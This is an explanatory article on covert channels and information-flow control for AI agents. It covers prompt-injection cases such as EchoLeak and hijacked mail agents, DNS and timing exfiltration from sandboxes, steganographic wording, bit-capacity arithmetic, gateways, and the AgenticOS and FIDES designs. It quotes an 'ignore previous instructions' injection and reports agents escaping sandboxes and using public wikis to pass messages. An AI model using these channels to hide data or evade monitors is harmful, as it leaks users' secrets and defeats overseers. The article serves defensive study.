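# Information-flow labels and covert-channel control for AI agents: timing, padding and pacing against data exfiltration

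## Covert channels and the AI agents that can use them

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model picks the next step of a task and ordinary software carries it out, such as searching a mailbox, fetching a web page or posting a message. An agent that holds private data and can also reach outsiders can leak the data. The leak can be open, as when the data appears in the text of an email, or covert. In a covert channel, the sender deliberately passes information through something not meant to carry it, such as the length of a message or the time it arrives. Computer scientists have studied covert channels in operating systems since the early 1970s, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups took up the problem for AI agents.

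### An agent that reads mail and sends it

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an office assistant that can read a user's mailbox and send mail. The user asks it to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of those emails is from an attacker and contains instructions to ignore previous instructions and forward the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the attacker receives that email. This attack is called prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in content that an agent reads and may follow. The attacker doesn't need to break into the mailbox, because the assistant can carry out the instructions with its existing permissions to read and send mail.

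The agent's working cycle, called the agent loop, explains why this can succeed. The surrounding program sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, which are functions such as "search mail" or "send mail". The model returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. The attacker's email therefore enters the conversation as a tool result, next to the user's request and the private mail, and the model cannot reliably treat one part of its input as instructions and another only as data. The loop also gives a defender a place to intervene, because the model can only request a tool call and the program decides whether to run it.

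Attacks of this kind have worked on real products. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. In January 2025, the firm Aim Security showed that a single crafted email could make Copilot leak confidential data. When the user later asked an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. The user's software then sent confidential data out in a web request that it made automatically, without a click, while displaying the answer. Microsoft deployed a fix in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure, and said it had no evidence of real-world exploitation.

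Agents other than Copilot were vulnerable too. The attack tool in *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) hijacked email agents in 73.54% of controlled trials with synthetic mailboxes. Against deployed apps, it needed fewer than two attempts on average to succeed. The researchers notified 67 vendors. So far 22 have formally acknowledged the problem, and the work has led to 16 entries in CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities.

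In EchoLeak, the outgoing request contained the stolen data in readable form, so a filter applied to that request could have caught it. Many checks are applied to the wrong output. *Silent Egress* (2026) recorded the agent's network traffic as well as its written answers, and found that tool calls leaked sensitive information that a check of the text alone would miss. If a defender responds by inspecting every request for secrets, the attacker has a reason to use a covert channel, because a message can carry a secret without containing any part of it.

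### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described the general problem: a customer runs a service, which is someone else's program, on his own data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson noted that leaks are harder to detect than incorrect results, because the customer has the incorrect results as evidence, while a leak generally leaves no sign.

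In Lampson's simplest examples, the service writes the data into a file in its owner's directory or sends the owner a message. It can also encode data in the bill, since the owner must get a copy. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills would cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and that eliminating it would take much more far-reaching measures. More subtly, the service can vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that another program running at the same time can detect the changes in speed. This channel is noisy, but codes from information theory can get a message through as long as the load has any effect on the other program's speed, though the rate may be very low.

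The bill is the closest early parallel to an agent's outgoing email. Both must be sent to a reader who is entitled to them, and both can carry information beyond their stated content.

### Storage, timing and side channels

Lampson used "covert" only for channels "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the machine load, and put files and bills in separate categories. Later usage is broader. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), a manual for the US National Computer Security Center, divides covert channels into two kinds. In a storage channel, one process writes a value, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. In a timing channel, the sender varies its use of a resource, such as processor time, and the receiver measures the effect on response time.

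An agent can use a storage channel by encoding data in the length of an email, the order of items in a list or an odd character in a word. It can use a timing channel by varying the gap between two emails. Gligor remarks that in theory the two kinds are not fundamentally different, and an agent that stays silent shows why. A missing email can carry information, as in a storage channel, but the receiver needs a clock to know that the time for the email has passed, as in a timing channel. The distinction is still useful in practice because rewriting a message to a standard form, which targets storage channels, doesn't change when the message is sent.

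A side channel leaks information through the same sorts of trace as a covert channel, but without a sender intending it. In the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a *covert channel* requires "two cooperating entities", whereas in a *side channel* an attacker infers a secret from running time, memory use, power consumption and similar by-products. An assistant has a side channel if it takes longer to reply whenever it works on one particular client's files, and an eavesdropper can learn from the delays which client that is. If a hijacked assistant delays its replies to spell out a password, it is operating a covert channel, even if the delays look the same from outside.

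A covert channel is harder to defend against than a side channel, which leaks whatever the work happens to reveal, because a covert sender deliberately chooses the secret and the code and can repeat whatever gets lost. Some work on agents does not use intent to distinguish the two. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, reserves "covert" for data hidden in the content of a message and classes timing and size as side channels, even when a compromised agent controls them deliberately.

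### What an agent can vary

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, propose an operating system that takes raw network access away from agents and leaves them only structured requests. They then list what an agent can still vary under those restrictions:

- **Timing.** The mailbox assistant can send its summary at 10:02 or at 10:05.
- **Length.** The summary can run to 180 words or to 210, with both perfectly acceptable.
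- **Presence.** The assistant can make a call or not make it.
- **Selection.** It can pick one of several legitimate summaries or phrasings, and it can list three milestones in any of six orders.

An agent that writes free text has more ways to hide data in the content. Metere's catalogue of carriers includes invisible characters, letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones, and runs of extra spaces, none of which a human reader is likely to notice.

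Ordinary wording can also carry hidden data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment, TrojanStego, with models fine-tuned to hide 32-bit secrets in the text they generate. A receiver who knew the code recovered the secrets with 87% accuracy on prompts the models had not seen, and with more than 97% after taking a majority vote over three outputs. Human readers had difficulty telling the texts from normal ones. These figures indicate what wording can carry, but an assistant hijacked by a single injected email, without such training, may well manage less.

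*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six signals from web-browsing agents arrive intact. The test page offered four references, exactly one of which matched what the agent was looking for, and tied each to a different observable behaviour. The researchers then tried to tell which reference the agent had picked from the requests that reached their own server.

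| What the server observes | Most it can carry per use (bits) | Trials that produced a signal | Correct readings among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request comes | 1 | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| Which of k addresses it goes to | log₂ k | 98.7% | 93.8% |
| How many requests come (k possible counts) | log₂ k | 90.2% | 73.5% |
| The order of m requests | log₂ m! | 94.1% | 67.9% |
| Delay, sorted into b ranges | log₂ b | 87.3% | 58.6% |
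| Amount of data fetched, sorted into b ranges | log₂ b | 41.5% | 62.4% |

The agents in this test had no secret to send and no accomplice. They followed the references that suited their task, and the design of the page turned their choices into signals, so the experiment falls somewhere between a side channel and a covert channel. The ranking also applies only to web browsing. Size did badly because the signal depended on agents fetching only part of a file, and many requests do not do this. Size could work better in email, where an agent that writes its own message controls the exact length and any recipient can count the characters.

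### Counting the bits

The formulas in the table all follow from the rule that a free choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits. There are 2ᵇ different messages of b bits, and the sender needs a separate option for each, so 2ᵇ cannot exceed N. Two options carry at most one bit, and sixteen carry at most four. Each further free choice multiplies the number of possible sequences, so the bits add, and n choices among N options carry at most n × log₂ N bits.

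An agent that can make only yes/no choices needs 256 of them to leak a 256-bit cryptographic key. With 16 options, each choice carries 4 bits, so the agent needs 64 choices. With ten acceptable phrasings, each choice carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so it needs 78. At one choice a minute, the yes/no agent takes a little over four hours and the 16-option agent takes 64 minutes.

Real agents can vary several features of a message at once. If an email can independently take any of 16 phrasings, 8 lengths and 4 sending times, there are 16 × 8 × 4 = 512 combinations, so each email can carry nine bits and 29 emails are enough to leak the key. If a defender standardises the phrasing perfectly but does nothing else, each email can still carry five bits, and the attacker needs 52 emails. That is a modest improvement, given that phrasing is probably the hardest of the three features to standardise.

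The capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry, in bits per use or bits per second. Gligor's definition adds that the information has to arrive free of error. By that standard log₂ N is a ceiling, and a channel reaches it only if the receiver always identifies the chosen option. Noise lowers it. The results of Liang and colleagues allow a rough estimate for their four-option test, on the assumption that wrong readings fall evenly on the other three options and that a trial without a signal delivers nothing:

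capacity per trial ≈ t × [log₂ 4 − H(p) − (1 − p) × log₂ 3]

Here t is the share of trials that produced a signal, p is the share of those read correctly, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty about whether a given reading is right. The ceiling is two bits. The choice of address comes out at about 1.5 bits per trial and the delay at about 0.3. Trials also differed in duration, 6.4 seconds for the first and 26.5 for the second, so the rates are roughly 0.24 and 0.012 bits per second, a twentyfold gap between two channels with the same ceiling. (Timing channels in general need a finer analysis than this, because shorter delays also leave time for more messages.)

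### The attacker, and why leakage does not reach zero

Defences against covert channels usually start from a pessimistic assumption about the agent. Metere assumes that the attacker already controls what the agent tries to send and when, and knows how the defences work. The attacker does not control the software around the agent, including the checkpoint that its messages pass through and that checkpoint's settings. An accomplice outside can observe the agent's outputs. For the mailbox assistant, this might be the recipient of an email, a member of a chat channel or the owner of a website it visits. Zhao and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who can run arbitrary code inside the agent's compartment, and trust only the hardware isolation and the small kernel beneath it.

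How the attacker gained control makes no difference here. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that an injected email and poisoned model weights can lead to the same tool calls, and a secure design has to handle both. Assuming the attacker already controls the agent also means the defender doesn't have to recognise every injection. Microsoft had a classifier for this purpose, and the EchoLeak email got past it. However, security then depends entirely on the surrounding software, which has to restrict an honest agent as tightly as a hijacked one.

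Even with all of that software intact, an agent can leak some information as long as it can choose whether to send a message. If the system allows the mailbox assistant to send only one fixed sentence, at nine each morning, the assistant can't encode anything in the wording, length or timing. But it can still send the sentence or hold it back, which gives an accomplice watching the inbox one bit a day. Metere concedes that an agent "can always leak one bit" in this way, and Zhao and colleagues accept that covert channels cannot be completely eliminated.

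Total isolation, which forbids a confined program to call any other program, is sufficient to confine it, but Lampson dismissed it as quite impractical. Under another of his rules, masking, the caller determines everything the confined program puts into legitimate and covert channels. A companion rule has the system enforce the caller's specification, slowing the program down if necessary. Applied to the assistant, masking would mean that the sentence goes out at nine whatever the assistant does. This closes the channel and satisfies non-interference, the requirement that public outputs stay the same whatever the secrets are. However, the manager then learns nothing from the sentence, because it goes out regardless of the status it is supposed to report.

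For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson proposed the less demanding option of bounding the capacity of the covert channels, and US government criteria later put numbers on such bounds. Metere has the same aim for agents, which is to make the capacity too low for a key or a customer record to leak at a useful rate, and to measure the remaining capacity so that others can check the claim. How low the capacity must be depends on the secret. At one bit a day, the 256-bit key takes 256 days to leak, and an owner who replaces it every month loses about 30 of its bits before it expires. The answer to a yes/no question, such as whether a merger is going ahead, is only one bit, so it leaks on the first day.

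## Sending every output through one checkpoint

A limit on leakage does little unless it covers every path out of the system, because the capacities of separate paths add up. Suppose the mailbox assistant sends ten emails a day and each can carry nine bits, for a total of 90 bits. The defender standardises, pads and paces the emails until each carries only one bit, for a total of ten. But the assistant can also fetch a web page every minute from any of 16 addresses, with no controls. Each choice of address can carry four bits, so the fetches can carry 4 × 1,440 = 5,760 bits a day. The controls on email have reduced the daily total from 5,850 bits to 5,770, or by about 1.4%, and a 256-bit key can still leak through the fetches in about an hour.

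Labels protect data only if every tool that can send it out enforces them. A rule against sending customer records to outsiders won't prevent a leak if the mail tool enforces it but the web tool doesn't. The usual remedy is a gateway, a single checkpoint that all of an agent's output must pass through.

### What the checkpoint has to guarantee

Since the early 1970s, security engineers have used the term *reference monitor* for a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs. It must always be invoked, resist tampering, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. *Causality Laundering* (2026) applies these requirements to ARM, a monitor for agents' tool calls.

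ARM is a proxy between the model and the server that hosts the tools, and it checks each call it receives before forwarding it. It receives every call only if the model has no other route to the tools, which depends on how the customer sets up the system. GitLab, whose platform stores and builds software, documents how such a condition can fail. Its sandbox checks an agent's network requests against a list of allowed domains, but the sandbox needs certain software and privileges to start. If either is missing, the job runs without the sandbox and logs a warning. A newer setting makes the job fail instead.

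Replies to the user are easy to leave out of the checkpoint. The monitor in *Kairos* (2026) runs on every event entering or leaving the agent's host machine, and can hold messages to outsiders until it has checked them. It doesn't hold replies to the agent's user, because *Kairos* treats harm from that text as out of scope. But in the EchoLeak attack on Copilot, the data left when the user's software displayed a reply.

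To resist tampering, ARM runs in a separate process from the model, and the agent cannot change its rules. Other controls are much weaker. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an article by the chief executive of the software firm Coder, describes a scale for the strength of sandbox controls, from 0 (no enforcement) to 4 (enforcement built into the structure of the system). The program inside the sandbox can ignore a level 1 control, such as a setting that directs traffic through a proxy, so the control is useless against an attacker who already controls the agent. At level 3, the core of the operating system enforces the control, and nobody can reverse it once it is in place.

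*Agenra* (2026) addresses the third requirement with a small core written in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs about them. The core checks each tool call against an installed policy. But the proofs can't make up for a rule that the policy's author forgot. If an attacker has corrupted the address directory, the core can also follow its rules correctly and still approve a message to the wrong person.

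### AgenticOS: structured calls instead of a network connection

An ordinary operating system gives programs general-purpose operations, such as opening a file, connecting to a server or starting another program. An agent can combine these to do far more than its task requires. Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Tencent, proposed AgenticOS in June 2026. It gives the agent only structured calls, such as FetchJSON and SendMessage, and carries out the underlying operations itself.

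The agent runs in an Agent Capsule, an isolated compartment. Its calls go to the Logic Shutter, which decides whether to allow them. Approved calls go to the Semantic Boundary Gateway, the only component that communicates with the outside world. The Ghost Kernel runs beneath all of these. It isolates the capsules' memory, allocates processor time and records cryptographic fingerprints of each capsule's initial contents. It accepts no general requests from the capsules.

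Before an agent starts, it must submit a manifest listing its inputs, permitted recipients, network domains, tools and the points where a person must approve an action. A program called Weaver then builds a capsule containing only the declared calls. If the manifest doesn't list network access, the capsule has no code for opening a connection or looking up a domain name. Otherwise, each network permission specifies a domain, a path on that domain, a method, a type of data and a budget.

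For the mailbox assistant, sending a summary would go roughly like this:

1. The manifest names the project emails as an input and the manager as a permitted recipient.
2. The assistant reads the emails through a declared call, and the Logic Shutter labels the data with its source.
3. The assistant writes the summary and calls SendMessage. It supplies the message in fixed fields, along with the identifier of the permission it is using.
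4. The Logic Shutter checks the call against the manifest, the labels, the remaining budget and earlier calls. It also checks for human approval if the manifest requires it, and records the decision in an audit log.
5. The approved request waits for the next fixed release window.
6. The gateway checks the fields, filters the content and pads the message to a standard size. It then logs in to the mail server, using credentials that the capsule never receives, and sends the message.

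If an injected email tells the assistant to forward private mail to an attacker, the request fails at step 4 because the manifest doesn't list the attacker as a recipient. But if an accomplice can read the manager's inbox, the assistant can still hide data in the permitted summary. AgenticOS has several measures against this and other covert channels:

| Measure | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Fixed slices of processor time | Signals sent by varying the load on a shared machine |
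| Fixed release windows | Signals in the exact time of a request |
| Fixed-size blocks, with random filler | Signals in the length of an output |
| Templates and fixed fields, for highly sensitive work | Signals in the choice of wording or order |
| Rate limits and budgets | The total number of signals, including whether a call happens at all |

Zhao and colleagues aim to reduce these channels to low-bandwidth risks that a defender can model and monitor, not to eliminate them. They describe AgenticOS as a conceptual architecture and report no measurements, so it is unknown how many bits per hour would still get through or how much slower each call would be. They expect calls to be slower than ordinary system calls because each one may pass through several layers.

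The design is strongest on the first requirement of a reference monitor, because the agent has no calls that bypass the checkpoint. It is weaker on the third, because the Logic Shutter needs a lot of trusted code to interpret requests, enforce policy, issue permissions, track labels and keep the log. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest splitting the Logic Shutter into separate, isolated parts for name lookups, web requests and files. They also warn that an undocumented low-level function in the system's standard library could give agents a back door. It remains difficult to prove end to end that a capsule's behaviour matches its manifest.

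Existing software also can't run unmodified in a capsule, which is a practical obstacle to adopting AgenticOS. A defender who keeps an ordinary operating system has to find and close the paths that AgenticOS would leave out.

### Name lookups that stayed open

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. If a computer doesn't know an address, its query passes through other servers until it reaches one responsible for that domain. The owner of that server can see the name in the query. A program that can look up any name can therefore send information to an outsider by putting it in the name. Blocking ordinary internet connections doesn't prevent this, because the program never connects to the outsider's machine.

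AWS, Amazon's cloud division, left this path open in its Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, which runs code for AI agents. AWS had advertised the service's Sandbox mode as completely isolated, with no external access. BeyondTrust (2026), a security firm, found that name lookups still worked and used them to extract files and send in commands. An attacker first had to get code running in the interpreter, and a prompt injection could be enough to do that. The damage depended on the interpreter's permissions. A default role in AWS's starter kit could read all the account's stored secrets and all its files in S3, Amazon's storage service.

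BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix in November, rolled it back, and said in December that it would change the documentation instead. When BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, AWS replied that its services were "operating as expected". It explained that Sandbox mode allowed name lookups because programs needed them to reach S3. It said customers who wanted complete isolation should use VPC mode, where they control lookups themselves.

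As AWS said, S3 needs name lookups, but only for S3's own names. AWS closed the path in April 2026, and Sonrai Security's *Global S3* confirms that names outside S3 no longer resolve. Sonrai then found that code in the sandbox could read from and write to other organisations' S3 storage, so an attacker could use that storage to exchange data with the code. Sonrai regards this as intended behaviour with a security risk, and recommends VPC mode with access restricted to named storage areas. AWS's product documentation page *Resource management* now describes Sandbox mode as having limited external network access, including to S3.

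*ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (Check Point Research, 2026) describes a similar gap in ChatGPT's code environment, which blocked direct connections but still allowed name lookups. A single malicious prompt could make ChatGPT leak later messages and uploaded files. In one demonstration, a custom version of ChatGPT posing as a doctor leaked a patient's name and its own medical assessment. A filter that looked only for passages copied from the uploaded file could have missed the assessment.

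ChatGPT normally requires a user's approval before a customised version sends data to an outside service. It didn't request approval here because the model treated the code environment as unable to send data out, and so didn't classify the lookups as a transfer. When asked whether it had sent the data anywhere, ChatGPT answered no. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence of malicious use.

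An agent can also use an approved destination to reach further destinations. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents exploited flaws in an approved server for downloading software packages and used its internet connection (GitLab, *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can*, 2026).

### Output paths to find

Elad Meged of Novee Security, who tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, advises defenders to follow an agent's output beyond the point where a check approves it. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he recommends tracing every place where a later stage with different privileges uses that output. An inventory should cover at least these paths:

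- **Network connections.** List every destination the agent can contact, including package servers, and find out what those servers can contact in turn. Test the restrictions from inside the sandbox as well. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports a flaw in Vercel's sandbox that could let data out despite a list of approved destinations.
- **Name lookups.** Find out which names the system will look up for the agent, and block any that its task doesn't need. This applies in AgenticOS too, where a manifest can grant a call named ResolveDNS.
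- **Rendered links and images.** When displaying an answer triggers a web request, as in EchoLeak, the request may come from the user's own computer, where a monitor on the agent's machine can't see it, so the gateway has to check addresses before it releases the answer.
- **Logs.** A log that copies tool inputs and results may have many more readers than the original data. Check who can read it and whether an outside monitoring service receives a copy. The AgenticOS audit log records digests, which are short fingerprints of the inputs and outputs.
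- **Error messages.** A refusal can reveal something about the data or rule behind it, and *Causality Laundering* is concerned with leaks through this kind of feedback. Removing the feedback has a cost, because an agent that doesn't know about a refusal may continue as if its action had succeeded. *Kairos* therefore requires the monitor to tell it.
- **Shared files.** Include caches, package servers and any other storage that two agents or accounts can use. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes how isolated ChatGPT environments could leave notes for one another in an internal package service. In Check Point's demonstration, a victim's email data reached another account this way. OpenAI has since taken the service out of use.
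- **Public comments.** A coding agent may post its results in a public discussion of a bug. Meged got agents to run commands that their checks had approved as read-only, and the output then appeared in the public thread. Anthropic's system revealed secrets in these tests. Public pages can also carry messages between agents: Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that some OpenAI agents used public wiki pages as message boards, which later needed cleaning up.

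## Labelling data and checking where it flows

A gateway receives every outgoing message, but the text alone doesn't show whether the recipient is entitled to the information. For example, a sentence about quarterly sales may be a leak if it goes to the wrong colleague. The gateway therefore needs a label on each piece of data. A confidentiality label records who may read the data, and an integrity label records how far to trust its source.

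### How labels combine

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, set out the mathematics that label systems still use. The model has a finite set of labels and a relation, x ⊑ y, which means that data labelled x may flow to a place labelled y. Any two labels have a join, x ⊔ y, the least restrictive label at least as strict as both. A set of labels with this structure is a lattice. Anything derived from data labelled x and data labelled y gets the label x ⊔ y, so the system can label the result without analysing how a program combined the two.

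The simplest lattice has two labels, *public* and *secret*, with public ⊔ secret = secret. A more useful confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. The join of two such labels is their intersection, because only someone who may read both sources may read a text based on both.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an office example. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't authorised to have them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label

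{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the agent may not send Marco a summary, or any other reply, on its own authority. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go. There is no attacker in this example. The label guards against an honest mistake by the agent.

Integrity labels can be sets too, listing everyone who could have written the data. When data is combined, its label is the union of the sources' labels, so a text based on one document by Priya and another by Marco is labelled {Priya, Marco}. Many systems use only two labels, *trusted* and *untrusted*, and a single untrusted source makes the result untrusted.

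### FIDES: from tool result to tool call

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, a program that runs the agent loop, tracks both kinds of label and checks them before each tool call. With the mailbox assistant, basic label tracking works like this:

1. The user's request enters the conversation as trusted and public. FIDES assumes that the user, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are honest.
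2. The assistant calls the tool that reads mail. Code wrapped around the tool labels the result, either as a whole or field by field. An email's readers might be its sender and recipients, and its text is untrusted if an attacker could have written it.
3. The program appends the result to the conversation and joins its label to the conversation's label. The attacker's email makes the whole conversation untrusted.
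4. The program queries the model and gives the answer the label of the entire conversation, because it can't tell precisely which parts of the input influenced the model.
5. If the model requests a tool call, the program compares the labels on the request and its arguments with the policy for that tool. It runs the call only if the policy permits it.
6. The result of the call gets a label at least as strict as those on the request, the arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. Anything the tool may have written gets the same label, so data can't lose its label by passing through a file.

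Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for step 5:

- **Consequential actions.** The call runs only if the request and all its arguments are trusted.
- **Confidentiality.** The call runs only if everyone who can read the channel, such as all the recipients of an email, may read the data in it.

The injected instruction to forward private mail to an outside address violates both the confidentiality policy and the policy on consequential actions. With only the confidentiality policy, an attacker could still make the assistant send messages, but only to people already entitled to read the contents. The assistant could send secrets to a new reader if only the policy on consequential actions applied and no untrusted text had entered the conversation. FIDES would treat that release as intentional, an arrangement known as robust declassification.

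These checks provide explicit secrecy, which covers the data that calls carry but not what an observer can infer from which calls the agent makes. The model also excludes timing and message length.

### Label creep and hidden variables

The same rules can block the user's own request. Once the assistant has read the mailbox, the conversation is untrusted, and the policy on consequential actions stops it from sending the summary to the manager. Similarly, if the assistant reads twenty emails to Alex from twenty different people, the emails' reader sets have only Alex in common, so it can't reply to any of the senders, even about lunch. This tightening of labels as a conversation grows is called label creep, and one secret document restricts everything after it.

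FIDES limits label creep by hiding data from the planner, the part of the agent that chooses the next step with the help of the main model. When a tool result arrives, FIDES compares each part's label with the conversation's. If a part would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. The model can pass this name to another tool, and the program fills in the contents when it makes the call. For example, the model can forward three emails without reading them. The decision to send them stays trusted even though their text is untrusted, and a policy can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message body.

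A model has to read the emails to summarise them. FIDES uses a second, isolated model that has no tools, following a design that Simon Willison published in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. The main model has it summarise a variable, and the summary goes into a new variable with a label at least as strict as the source's. The main model then passes that variable's name to the mail tool. An injected email can still spoil the summary, for instance with an instruction to leave it empty, but it can't change the recipient or trigger another tool call.

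The hidden summary keeps its reader set, so the confidentiality policy would still forbid sending it to a manager who wasn't on the original emails. For message-sending tools, Costa and colleagues tested a looser rule that lets a call run despite failing the confidentiality check, provided the request is trusted. This rule allows the summary to be sent, but it also allows some mistakes. Suppose FIDES hides both emails in the Marco example and the agent then accidentally puts Priya's figures in its reply to Marco. The rule would allow the reply because the conversation is still trusted.

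Another remedy is to identify which messages influenced the model's answer and regenerate the answer from those alone. The new answer can have a less restrictive label because it doesn't depend on the other messages.

### Labels that limit the number of bits

Sometimes the main model needs information from hidden data to choose the next step. For example, the user might say "add a calendar event if one of these emails asks for a meeting". FIDES can have the isolated model check the emails and force its answer into a fixed format, in this case yes or no. The main model reads that answer. If it is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool.

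Costa and colleagues keep track of such answers by adding a type to the label. They order the types by how much information each can carry, so that yes/no ⊑ a choice from a list ⊑ free text.

| Permitted answer | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit |
| One of three listed tasks | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits |
| 100 characters, each a lower-case letter or a space | 100 × log₂ 27 ≈ 475 bits |
| Free text of any length | No fixed limit |

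A policy can then let an untrusted yes/no answer influence a consequential action while refusing untrusted text, because one bit is too small to contain an injected instruction. It can relax confidentiality in the same way, so that an agent may, for example, tell an outsider whether Alex is free on Friday without releasing the calendar.

However, the limit applies to each answer separately, and many answers can add up to a large release. Twenty yes/no answers can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases, enough to identify any salary below a million pounds to the nearest pound. The type label doesn't record this total because a join works like a maximum, not a sum, so yes/no ⊔ yes/no is still yes/no. The conversation has the same type after 256 answers, which are enough to leak a 256-bit key, as it has after one.

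How much data can leak through the answers depends on who chooses the questions. In the threat model of Costa and colleagues, the main model is honest and never sees the untrusted text, so an attacker can influence only the answers to questions that the user's task requires. If the attacker already controls the main model, as Metere assumes, the attacker can make it ask for a secret key one bit at a time. Even an honest agent may need 500 answers to sort 500 emails into urgent and not urgent. Costa and colleagues note that a policy could also examine the history of messages and calls. Such a policy could count the answers and block any more once they reach a fixed leakage budget.

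### How FIDES performed on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals, set in a simulated office workspace, travel service, bank and Slack chat. Costa and colleagues paired every user task with every attacker goal from the same environment, using injected instructions written by an attacker who knows the agent's tools. They compared FIDES with a basic planner, which puts every tool result directly into the conversation, and averaged the results over five runs.

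With GPT-4o as the model and policies off, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. Turning the policies on reduced both numbers to zero. The policies therefore provide the security, and the hidden variables mainly help the agent finish more tasks when the policies are on.

The count of zero successful attacks depends on two choices by Costa and colleagues. First, they discounted three attacks that AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted as successes against FIDES, after checking them by hand. The benchmark can, for example, count a call as a success even when a policy has blocked it. Second, they labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This tests the mechanism cleanly, but a real defender has no list of the places where attacks will appear.

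The table gives the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over the four environments.

| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, policies off | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, policies off | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Basic planner, policies on | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES, policies on | 50.0% | 60.8% |

With policies on, FIDES scored higher than the basic planner by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. With policies off, its extra machinery lowered the score by 6.3 points with o1, the figure Costa and colleagues highlight, and by 23.7 with GPT-4o. For a defender deciding whether to adopt FIDES, the most useful comparison is between the first and last rows, because the alternative is usually an agent with no policies. On that comparison, protection lowered the score by about 23 points with o1 and 34 with GPT-4o.

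Many of the failures were refusals that the policies require. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an injection would try to make it do. Other failures came from the model confusing variable names or making unnecessary calls. Both models are long superseded, and newer ones may well make fewer of these errors, but the policies would still require the refusals.

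The tests also left out two parts of the design. The tested version didn't force answers into fixed formats, which most AgentDojo tasks didn't need, so the results don't show how well this works in practice. It also decided which data to hide based only on whether the data was trusted, without considering confidentiality.

### Who assigns the labels

Microsoft has since added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature for Python. Developers label the data each tool returns as trusted or untrusted, and as public, private or user identity. User identity is the strictest level and is for credentials and personal data. Developers can also configure a tool that sends or changes data so that it rejects untrusted conversations or anything above a set confidentiality level.

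Microsoft illustrates this with an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A malicious report contains instructions to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a public comment. Reading the file makes the conversation private, and the comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the comment or asks the user to approve it. Three levels are easier to assign than lists of readers, but they can't express the Marco example, where Priya is allowed to see figures that Marco isn't.

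If a developer forgets to label a tool, Agent Framework treats the tool's output as untrusted and public. This default fails closed for integrity but open for confidentiality, though Microsoft describes it as failing closed. If the file-reading tool is unlabelled, for example, the secrets count as public and the confidentiality check allows the comment. Developers can change the default to private, but this causes more refusals.

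Software can assign some labels without any work from the user. Microsoft worked with GitHub on GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The server labels files and bug reports from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. These labels are coarse, so if an employee pastes an outsider's bug report into a private repository, any injection in it is labelled trusted.

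Microsoft has released a gateway that adds labels for MCP servers that don't supply them. Someone still has to describe the structure of each tool's output, write a function that carries labels from arguments to results, and write or choose a policy. IBM Research proposes inferring labels from an agent's source code and configuration, then checking them against its network traffic and file use.

A label that is too strict causes refusals, which people notice, and approval requests, which people may learn to click through. Microsoft warns that relying on human approval erodes vigilance. If a label is too loose, the check passes and the log shows a permitted call, so nothing alerts anyone to the error. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might upgrade a document to trusted after an injection classifier has cleared it. This would reduce refusals, but security would then depend on a classifier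 that can make mistakes, as Microsoft's did in the EchoLeak attack.

### Labels that outlast a conversation

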